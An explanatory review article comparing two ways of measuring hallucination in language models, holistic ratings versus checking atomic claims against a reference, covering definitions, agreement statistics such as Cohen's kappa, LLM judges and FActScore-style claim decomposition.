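# Measuring hallucination in language models: subjective ratings versus checking claims against a reference

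## What hallucination is and the two ways to measure it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The text tends to be fluent whether or not it is right. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents as fact something that is false or that the material it had to follow does not support. Examples include a made-up book title in a reading list and a summary that gives a date not found in the original article.

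Anyone choosing between models, or deciding whether one is fit for a task, will want to know how often models hallucinate. There are two main ways to measure this. In a rating, a person or another language model judges how hallucinated an answer seems as a whole, either on a scale (1 to 5, say) or by choosing between two answers. In claim checking, a person or a program splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and compares each claim with a reference. The reference is whatever is used to decide whether a claim is correct, such as a source document, a written script, an agreed answer, a database or a set of web pages.

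The two methods can give quite different numbers for the same answer, partly because "hallucination" has more than one meaning.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term's use in language research to machine translation, where it described translations completely detached from the source sentence. Summarization researchers then extended it to any part of a summary that the original document does not support. When *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the field shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the most inclusive definition was "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

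Ji and colleagues divided hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine but the original news article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is something the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the article does not mention China, a sentence in the summary about vaccine trials there is an extrinsic hallucination, even though it may well be true.

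Because of that possibility, it helps to distinguish two properties. An answer is faithful if the given reference supports everything in it. It is factually correct if it contains no false claims about the world, whatever the reference contains. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test set of machine-written summaries, gives an example of a statement that is true but unfaithful. The source passage says that water has a smell, but the model's summary says that water is odorless. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reverse with a news text that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but false, while one that silently corrects it is true but unfaithful.

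Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define tests of faithfulness and factual correctness for answers to factual questions. An answer fails on faithfulness if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. It fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific assertion, such as a name, date or number, is untrue. A claim can lack support without contradicting the reference, because the reference may not address it, and evaluators disagree about how to treat such claims.

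In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) draw the boundary differently, arguing that hallucination and factuality are separate problems because they involve different sources. They define factuality as correctness judged by outside authorities, and hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or the user's input. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since held them. The answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. In another, a model receives a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers "Paris", they count the answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though Paris did host the games.

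This distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low will hallucinate less, even without new information, but an out-of-date model needs newer information. The distinction is hard to apply, though, because people outside the company that built a model can seldom inspect its training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models were trained on, and by asking about animals and products that do not exist.

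Researchers have not settled on one definition since. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses the narrower definition, in which a hallucination is a claim without support in the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, counts both conflicts with world knowledge and departures from the user's input as hallucinations. Under this broader definition, the Tokyo answer is a hallucination, as is any other false statement.

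Liu and colleagues think the definitions have more in common than it seems. Each assumes a reference "world" that determines what is true and a rule for what to do when sources conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not. Whether the reply counts as a hallucination depends on which reference the evaluator chooses, so a reported hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the answers were compared with.

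### Scoring an answer and comparing it

The split between rating and claim checking is older than chatbots. Ji and colleagues found two main forms of human evaluation in the work they surveyed. In "scoring", annotators rated the level of hallucination within a range. In "comparing", they compared the output with a baseline or a ground-truth reference. The split has shifted slightly since then. A preference for the less hallucinated of two outputs is still a judgement of the whole answer, so it belongs with ratings. Comparison with a ground truth has developed into claim checking.

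Early programs checked claims against a reference in a simple way. One family of methods that Ji and colleagues describe reduces sentences to triples of subject, relation and object. "Brad Pitt was born in 1961" becomes (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1961), the reference yields (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1963), and the mismatched years reveal the error. The weakness of these methods was that mistakes in extracting the triples carried over into the verdict.

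Language models now do much of this work. An LLM judge is a model prompted to rate or check another model's answer. Qi and colleagues reviewed 105 automatic methods and put LLM judges in their own category. Other categories include methods that gather evidence and compare the text with it, and methods that use no reference and look for signs of uncertainty in the model or inconsistency among its answers. But an LLM judge is a kind of evaluator rather than a method. It can rate an answer 4 out of 5 or check each claim against a source document in the prompt, and these two methods are as different for a machine as they are for a person.

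### A constructed example

In this invented case, a medical school uses a language model to play a patient so that students can practise taking a history. The model has to keep to a script of fixed facts about a 58-year-old woman with chest pain. A student asks what brings her in and how her health is in general. The model's reply contains six claims.

| Claim in the reply | Content of the script | Strict check | Check for contradictions |
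|---|---|---|---|
| The pain began two days ago | The same | Supported | No conflict |
| It gets worse on the stairs | The same | Supported | No conflict |
| She smokes ten cigarettes a day | The same | Supported | No conflict |
| Her father had a heart attack | The same | Supported | No conflict |
| She takes no regular medicine | A daily tablet for high blood pressure | Unsupported | Contradiction |
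| Her sister has asthma | Nothing about a sister | Unsupported | No conflict |

A rater reads the whole reply and gives it 4 on a scale where 5 means no hallucination. A strict checker asks whether the script supports each claim and finds that two of the six are unsupported, or 33%. A checker who looks only for contradictions finds that the script contradicts one of the six, or 17%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the rating of 4 is the hardest of these numbers to interpret. It may come from a rater who noticed the denial about medicine and thought it minor, or from one who noticed nothing and never gives a 5. The counts are easier to trace because anyone with the script can repeat them, but they give the two unsupported claims equal weight. A student who never hears of the blood-pressure tablet could get the diagnosis wrong, while the sister's asthma probably changes nothing. The counts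 also depend on how the checker divides the text into claims. If the onset of the pain and its worsening on the stairs count as one claim, the strict rate rises from 33% to 40% for the same reply.

The two checks can disagree even when a benchmark records only a yes or no for each answer, as many do. Both flag this reply. But if the model had got the medicine right and the rest of the reply were unchanged, the strict checker would still report a hallucination because of the sister, while the checker who looks for contradictions would report none.

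Factual correctness is hard to apply to a case like this. The patient is fictional and the script is all there is to know about her, so the claim about the sister is neither true nor false. Liu and colleagues classify claims as true, false or unknown, and they would mark this one as unknown rather than automatically call it a hallucination. A medical school might be stricter if it needs every student to meet the same patient. In practice, evaluators of simulated patients have used both ratings and scripts.

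### Reliability and validity

Any of these numbers can be judged on its reliability and its validity. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, call an instrument reliable if it produces similar results under consistent conditions. This applies both to different raters judging the same answer and to one rater judging it again a week later. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which is about tests of language models, describes construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. If ten raters all give the simulated patient 4 out of 5, the rating looks reliable, but it may not be a valid measure of hallucination, because the raters may have been responding to politeness or good grammar.

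Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for validity. If annotators disagree, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. They add that annotators can agree and still be wrong, as two witnesses to an event may be if they share a prejudice.

The shared prejudice is easy to find in LLM judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it holds the same false belief as the model under test. Judges in that study inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula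 for correlated observations, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), those ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / 2.89). In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system came out significantly better only if the analyst ignored the shared errors.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a legal study, had three human annotators and three LLM judges score the same material from 1 to 5. The LLM judges agreed with one another far more than the humans did, but their scores followed a shared pattern and did not match the human consensus well. All six raters ranked the three experimental settings in the same order, so LLM judges may be usable for ranking even when their scores can't be relied on.

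Raters can also agree and still be wrong because they are all answering the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating language models and an LLM judge that looked for statements in conflict with the facts. When one model reported a teammate's error, the judge counted the erroneous statement in the report as a hallucination, although the model had not asserted it. Three capable judges, scored in the same way, made the same mistake. A stronger judge would not have helped, because the test was whether the output contained something incompatible with the facts, when it should have been whether the model asserted something false. The judges were checking for contradictions rather than rating a general impression, so comparison with known facts does not by itself make a measurement valid.

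### Agreement between raters in numbers

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It overstates how consistent the raters are when one verdict is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio describe two annotators who both assign one label to 95% of items at random. They would agree on 90.5% of the items by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

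Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and negative values mean the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

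In each of two hypothetical sets of 100 answers, two raters decide whether to flag each answer as hallucinated, and they agree on 90.

| | Both flag | Only rater A flags | Only rater B flags | Neither flags | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags are rare | 4 | 5 | 5 | 86 | 0.90 | 0.836 | 0.39 |
| Flags are common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

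When flags are rare, each rater flags 9 answers and passes 91. Chance agreement is therefore 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.836, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. When flags are common, each rater flags half the answers, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold in their field, which only the second result meets.

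Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, regard such low values as a paradox that biases kappa, but kappa still has some merit. In the case where flags are rare, the two raters flagged 14 answers between them and agreed on only 4. Most of their 90% agreement comes from answers that neither flagged. If the purpose is to find hallucinations, 0.39 describes their performance better than 90% does. This difference matters more as models improve, because raters flag fewer answers.

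Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 are also common in this literature. Alpha handles any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that is more reliable when one label is rare. AC1 is 0.88 for the set with rare flags and 0.80 for the set with common ones, whereas kappa ranks the two sets in the opposite order. Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms, and they question whether kappa and AC1 are comparable. Looking for the four counts is safer, because a reader can calculate either statistic from them.

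## The case for rating the whole answer

### Answers without a reference

The case for ratings is strongest when no document can settle the question, such as whether to take a job in another city or how a trade dispute is likely to end. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, grant that checks against a reference give precise judgements that other people can audit. But such checks need a suitable body of evidence. Most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting has none, though a rater can still read the answer and judge it.

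Supporters of rating the whole answer also object that error labels describe the text but not its effect on the reader. A false statement that the model hedges and the user discounts gets the same label as one that the model asserts confidently and the user acts on.

Their own instrument is a questionnaire of ten statements, half positive and half negative. Users rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale. The statements cover factual accuracy, sources, logical coherence, deceptive presentation and response to correction, and the combined score runs from −1 to +1. In a trial, 193 people made 386 evaluations, which took an average of 4.2 minutes each. They scored factual accuracy at 0.34, the verifiability of sources at 0.18 and honest presentation at 0.09. A count of false claims would not have shown that users rated the sources and presentation lower than the facts.

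Müller and colleagues call this perceived reliability. They did not establish whether any of the answers was true, and they have not yet compared their scores with an objective measure of hallucination. The choice of rater also matters. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) mentions answers that seemed plausible to patients but that a medical professional could easily see were wrong. Patients' ratings of such answers would be useful for showing which errors patients miss, but they would not measure how often the model hallucinates.

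### Severity, emphasis and omission

Even where a reference exists, a count of false claims doesn't show how serious each one is. Wang (2026) points out in *ERRORQUAKE* that a wrong publication date and an invented court ruling each add one to an error count. Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 models with downloadable weights and had each answer scored for severity from 0 to 4, in half-point steps. Scores of 0.5 to 1 mark imprecision that keeps the gist, 2.5 to 3 errors that would mislead a typical reader, and 3.5 to 4 fabrication.

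To compare models, Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes. It relates the number N of errors with a severity of at least m to m itself:

log₁₀ N = a − bm

A small b means that severe errors are relatively common. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. In the upper part of the scale, where the formula applies, errors become about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek (10^0.655) and about 13 times rarer for Ministral (10^1.122). The error rate alone doesn't show this difference.

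How often this happens is less certain. On scores from LLM judges, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of b. Wang reports 85 such pairs out of 105 on human scores, but the human raters covered only 15 of the 21 models, so the lower count is safer. Ranking models by b also requires a fine scale. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.16, so a rating from 1 to 5 may not capture severity well.

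Claim checkers can take severity into account too. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, reports invented details in three tiers of severity instead of one overall rate. Invented medicines go in the top tier because they can directly harm a patient. A checker could likewise put the simulated patient's denial of her blood-pressure tablet and her invented sister in separate tiers. The severity argument therefore counts more against a single hallucination rate than against claim checking. Raters keep one advantage because they can weigh errors that nobody foresaw when drawing up the tiers.

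Omission and emphasis are harder to count. Suppose a student asks the simulated patient about her general health, and she mentions her smoking and her father's heart attack but not her tablet. The script supports everything she says, so a strict check finds nothing wrong, yet the student has missed something important. A summary of a drug trial might give five accurate sentences to the benefits and half a sentence to the deaths. A rater who knows the source can mark both answers down. It is debatable whether either is a hallucination, since the model has asserted nothing false. A low score alone also does not show whether the rater objected to an invented claim or an omission.

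### How people rate an answer

In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, annotators count cautious answers as free of hallucination, along with clumsily written answers that contain the correct information. They also pass an answer that is sound overall but partly inaccurate, and write down the inaccurate part. Other evaluators would fail that answer, so this rule alone can change a model's hallucination rate.

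The next step is to choose a scale and write anchors, which are descriptions of what each score means. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, wrote a set for LLM judges at the travel company Expedia. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *AraHalluEval*, wrote another for people rating Arabic summaries.

| Score | Jing and colleagues | Alansari and Luqman |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The source supports everything | No factual errors or omissions |
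| 4 | One minor unsupported item, which does not harm the reader's experience | Major facts correct, with minor inaccuracies or flaws of style |
| 3 | Several unsupported items, none of them harmful to the reader's experience | Partly correct, with omissions or distortions that affect the meaning |
| 2 | One or more false items, at least some of them harmful to the reader's experience | Many wrong or missing facts |
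| 1 | Mostly or entirely inaccurate, and harmful to the reader's experience | Major hallucinations or contradictions |

A 3 on the Expedia scale means that a summary's errors are harmless, while a 3 on the Arabic scale means that they change the meaning, so averages from the two scales are not comparable. On the Arabic scale, a summary can also lose a point for style alone, so a summary rated 4 may contain no hallucination.

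Jing and colleagues defend some subjectivity in such scales. "Very fast" is praise for a calculator but not for a car on a residential street with children, so they think users should adapt the anchors to the task. Without that adaptation, judges in their own study marked down acceptable text. The instructions told them to penalize adjectives without a basis in the source, but one of the tasks was to write lively descriptions of holiday properties.

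Alansari and Luqman used three native Arabic speakers with a background in language technology as raters and gave them a training session. After a pilot study, the researchers clarified the definitions and added counterexamples for borderline cases. Two raters judged each output independently, and a third person settled disagreements.

The main alternative to a tie-breaker is to average the raters' scores. Wang had three experts score 519 answers without knowing which model had written them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of three.

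The last step is to combine the scores of many answers into one figure for the model, which can hide severe errors. A mean of 4 out of 5 may come from a model that always scores 4, or from one that scores 5 on three-quarters of its answers and gives badly wrong answers that score 1 on the rest. Anyone who prefers ratings because they capture severity should want to see the whole distribution of scores.

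### How an LLM judge rates an answer

An LLM judge follows much the same protocol, but a prompt replaces the training session. Jing and colleagues tested whether a judge's scores fall as false content increases. They took 51 accurate five-sentence summaries of customer-service conversations and replaced the sentences one by one with altered versions. In one series the altered sentences contradicted the source, and in the other they added information missing from the source.

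| Altered sentences out of five | GPT-4's mean score, contradictions | GPT-4's mean score, unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 3.23 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

The first contradiction lowered the rating by 1.67 points, compared with only 0.77 for the first unsupported addition. This fits the rating anchors, which allow unverifiable details if they do not harm the reader's experience.

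Other judges did much worse with the same prompt. Claude 3 Haiku gave an average of 4.65 to summaries in which every sentence contradicted the source, while Llama 3.1 8B gave the accurate summaries only 2.62. Asking for reasons made GPT-4 stricter. Its average for the summaries with five unsupported additions was 1.29 with reasons and 2.16 without them.

These judges are now several generations old, but it still makes sense to test a judge before using it. In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for models that operate apps by looking at the screen. A candidate judge labels cases that experts have already labelled, and it joins the panel only if its accuracy passes a threshold. They publish each judge's accuracy next to the hallucination rates it reports. They warn that a judge can pass this test and still misjudge outputs unlike those in the expert set.

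Raza, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *HumaniBench*, use an LLM judge to score answers to questions about news photographs. Hallucination scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The prompt takes the judge through these steps:

1. Compare each statement in the answer with the source or with common knowledge.
2. Flag statements that the source does not support or that contradict known facts.
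3. Separate trivial elaborations from serious fabrications.
4. Consider what share of the answer is unsupported.
5. Choose a score with the help of verbal bands, from "no hallucination" (0–9) to "extreme hallucination" (90–100).
6. Return the score with a snippet that illustrates the problem.

The prompt also defines the score by a formula:

hallucination score = 100 × (unsupported or contradicted claims) / (all factual claims)

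The judge therefore combines the two methods, since it has to check claims to produce a rating. Its instructions can also conflict. The formula gives the simulated patient's original reply a 33, as in the strict check, which falls in the "moderate" band (30–49). But the reply could also fit the "minor" band (10–29), which covers answers with one or two slight inaccuracies or unsupported details. A judge that treated the denial of the tablet as a serious error might score the reply well above 33. The prompt has no rule for choosing among these scores.

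The published results suggest that the judge was not just applying the formula. A companion prompt defines faithfulness as the percentage of claims that agree with the source, so a model's hallucination and faithfulness scores should add up to roughly 100. On open-ended questions about scenes, GPT-4o scored 2.1 for hallucination and 76.5 for faithfulness, a total of 78.6. True statements that go beyond the photograph may explain part of the gap, because only the hallucination prompt allows widely known facts. The judge may also have relied partly on a general impression. The averages Raza and colleagues report cannot separate these explanations.

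### Ratings next to a count of wrong facts

AraHalluEval allows a direct comparison of the two methods because Alansari and Luqman used both on the same texts. Twelve models each summarized 100 Arabic news articles. Annotators rated each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5 and recorded its hallucination density, the share of its facts that were wrong. Density adjusts for length, since a longer summary has more room for errors.

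| Rating | Hallucination density of the models with that rating |
|---|---|
| 5 | GPT-4o 0.021, o3 0.032, Allam 0.066, DeepSeek-R1 0.075 |
| 4 | Qwen2.5 0.128, QwQ 0.147, Noon 0.277 |
| 3 | Llama 3 0.212, Jais 0.344, Gemma 0.410, Fanar 0.486 |
| 1 | Bloom 0.545 |

The two measures put the models in nearly the same order, but the rating is coarser. Fanar and Llama both have a 3, although Fanar's density of wrong facts is more than twice Llama's. The rating puts only one pair, Noon and Llama, in the wrong order. Noon has the higher rating, even though its density is also higher and annotators found fabrications in 31% of its summaries, compared with 19% of Llama's.

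There are several possible reasons. Llama failed to follow the instructions in 11% of its summaries and Noon in 1%, which may have swayed the raters. The rating scale also penalizes omissions, which density does not measure. The difference between the ratings may also be small, since each published rating is a single whole number for 100 summaries. Without the raters' reasons, it is hard to tell whether the ratings reflect something that the count leaves out or are simply less accurate.

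The close match elsewhere supports the use of ratings, but the conditions were favourable. The annotators had the original article in front of them and were marking individual errors in the same summaries. A user's quick impression may not match the error count as closely.

### How well automatic scores match human labels

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers look for automatic scores that agree with them. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six types of metric across four datasets, 37 language models from five families, and five methods of generating text. To compare the metrics with human labels, they used existing answers from two of the datasets, Begin (three sets of dialogues) and HaluEval (dialogues and question answering).

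The table gives each metric's weighted F1, which reflects both missed hallucinations and false alarms. A perfect metric scores 1, and random guessing scores between 0.50 and 0.56.

| Metric | How it works | Mean F1 | Range over the five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | A prompted language model classifies the answer | 0.74 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Ensemble | Combines the other five | 0.73 | 0.45–0.87 |
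| Critic | A classifier trained on dialogues | 0.67 | 0.49–0.83 |
| K-BertScore | Measures similarity in meaning to the source | 0.66 | 0.47–0.76 |
| Q² | Generates questions from the answer and compares the replies with the source | 0.57 | 0.40–0.87 |
| UniEval consistency | A model trained to score factual consistency | 0.54 | 0.36–0.75 |

The LLM judge is more notable for its consistency than for its average score. It never scored below 0.66, whereas every other metric fell below 0.50 on at least one dataset. On HaluEval's questions, though, Q² scored 0.87 to the judge's 0.66. Some of the other metrics' good scores are misleading. The UniEval evaluator scored 0.75 on one set of dialogues by flagging 2,949 of 2,950 answers as hallucinated, which worked only because most of them actually were.

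Kulkarni and colleagues then applied the metrics to new answers from the 37 models. On most metrics, scores did not improve steadily as models grew, and some pairs of metrics showed opposite trends. For example, the Gemma models often declined to answer. This lowered their K-BertScore because a refusal has little in common with the source, but the GPT-4 judge and Critic gave them better scores.

These results support using an LLM judge over the older automatic metrics when one method has to cover several tasks. They provide less evidence about rating by general impression, because the judge, the small model GPT-4o mini, had reference material. For the Begin dialogues, it compared the whole answer with the source text and gave a single verdict on whether the answer stayed within the source, added to it or contradicted it.

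Errors in the labels also make agreement with them a less reliable measure of a judge's accuracy. If an annotator overlooks an error and the judge catches it, the judge's correct answer is counted as a mistake. ChatGPT generated the hallucinated answers in HaluEval, so a metric that does well there may detect the errors ChatGPT was prompted to make rather than the ones that occur in ordinary use.

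Judges also do worse when they have to separate faithfulness from factual correctness. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built 1,336 test summaries, some of them with an added description of a person or place. For instance, the source mentions Belfast, and the summary adds that it is a city in the United Kingdom (true but unsupported) or in America (false). Because the researchers made these changes themselves, the labels do not depend on an annotator noticing them. GPT-4o had to classify each summary as having no hallucination, a true but unsupported one, or a false one. Its F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Letting it look up evidence in both the source and a knowledge base raised the score only to 0.50.

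## The case for checking each claim against a reference

### A verdict that others can check

Unlike a rater, a claim checker has to name the claim and the evidence, so other people can repeat the check, dispute the verdict or correct the answer. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), annotators compared model-written biographies with Wikipedia. One biography gave November 2023 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but Wikipedia gives November 2020.

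The same record can also be used to find the checkers' mistakes. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web, and found that three of the verdicts were wrong. One was about Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia mentions this work in its article on the newspaper but not in its article on Arbore. One wrong verdict in ten is a real weakness, but the team could measure it only because each verdict was about a particular claim.

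Checking each claim also shows where in an answer the errors occur. All the systems made more errors towards the end of a biography, which ratings of whole biographies could not have revealed. ChatGPT's share of supported claims also fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, though ratings of whole biographies could have revealed that pattern.

### How FActScore works

FActScore is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a chosen knowledge source supports:

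FActScore of an answer = supported atomic claims / all atomic claims

Four of the six claims in the simulated patient's reply are in the script, so the reply would score 67%. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers, excluding those on which it abstains.

Researchers had been comparing summaries by small units of content since at least 2004. Min and colleagues applied this approach to long answers from chatbots. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into claims, and annotators corrected the split. A second group of annotators then marked each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant to the request. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. These systems date from 2022 and 2023, and newer models do far better on such questions.

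The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions fairly well, and they warn against using the score for nuanced or debatable material. The assumption that every claim matters equally is the hardest to defend, as the example of the simulated patient's tablet and sister showed.

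Other researchers have kept the basic design. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version, and most other changes since 2023 concern how to extract a good list of claims from an answer.

### Splitting the answer

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible, complete in meaning, verifiable and independent of context. Indivisibility is hard to achieve. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) use the example that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This divides into one claim for each state, but one could split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

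How finely a text is split into claims affects its score. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied six splitting methods to the same biographies. Depending on the method, the average number of claims that accurately reflected the original text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography, and the FActScores also differed.

Overlapping claims can change a text's score. SAFE, a 2024 method that checks claims with Google searches, split one text into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If only "in the world" is wrong, three of the four claims are supported and the text scores 75%. If the splitter had produced only the last claim, the same text would score 0%. Repetition has a similar effect, so *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024),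 a test of biomedical answers, deletes repeated sentences before splitting.

Splitters can also introduce errors. One of the six methods produced the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees. If a checker marks that claim as unsupported, the splitter's mistake counts against the model under test. Wanner and colleagues recommend first comparing every claim with its original sentence and discarding any that the sentence does not support. For their own splitter, this removed only 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography.

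### Keeping the context

A claim also has to make sense without the sentences around it. FActScore's splitter leaves pronouns in place, so it can produce "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is.

Other gaps in a claim appear only when someone looks for evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out the subject of electric vehicles, so a checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was right.

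To see how often missing context affects the verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. When they used evidence from Google searches, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extractor. Some of these differences may come from the searches, which they ran separately for the two versions.

A claim that includes its whole background contains several pieces of information again. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, therefore aim for claims that can stand alone with as little added information as possible. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead tests keeping the claims short and checking each one again with the full original claim in view.

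Some sentences remain ambiguous even in context. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both fields, or that each benefited in one. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, discards a sentence like this when the surrounding text doesn't make its meaning clear. This avoids an unfair verdict but leaves the sentence unchecked.

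### Leaving out what nobody can check

A count of factual errors should exclude advice, opinions, fiction and figures of speech. FActScore and SAFE extract nearly everything as claims to check, which matters little for biographies but a lot for other answers. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE's claims included "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a specific event or state that someone could verify. Three annotators compared the two methods' lists of claims, looking for the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

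But a strict filter can remove too much. Metropolitansky and Larson ran several extractors on answers from Microsoft Copilot and compared the extracted claims with the details in the original sentences.

| Extractor | Claims extracted | Verifiable details covered | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 87.4% | 26.2% |
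| DnD | 27,717 | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore misses almost half of the verifiable details, so errors in them never reach the checker. DnD, another method from 2024, captures most of those details but also keeps a lot of unverifiable material. Claimify best balances keeping verifiable details with leaving out unverifiable ones, though its developers designed the test.

People also find this step difficult. When the three annotators decided which Copilot sentences contained a factual claim, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.44 at first and 0.72 after practice and discussion. Claim checking therefore still involves judgement, but other people can see where the checker used it by reading the list of extracted claims.

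### Evidence, verdict and total

The checker next looks for evidence, and skipping this step can make the score much less accurate. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check InstructGPT's claims from memory, it gave a FActScore of 82%, almost twice the human score of 42.5%. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, it gave 47.6%. For each of the three systems tested, the best automatic method came within two points of the human score.

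A claim checked against a reference can be judged supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with Google results. They found support for 55%, contradictory evidence for only 3%, and not enough evidence to decide on 42%. Some inconclusive claims were too vague, such as one about "a systematic review" that did not specify which review. For others, the search results did not confirm the connection between parts of the claim.

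VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category because contradictions were so rare. Of these 320 claims, 45% are unsupported, but annotators found evidence against only nine, so it would be a serious mistake to read 45% as the share of false claims. A published hallucination rate is much more informative if it reports contradicted and inconclusive claims separately.

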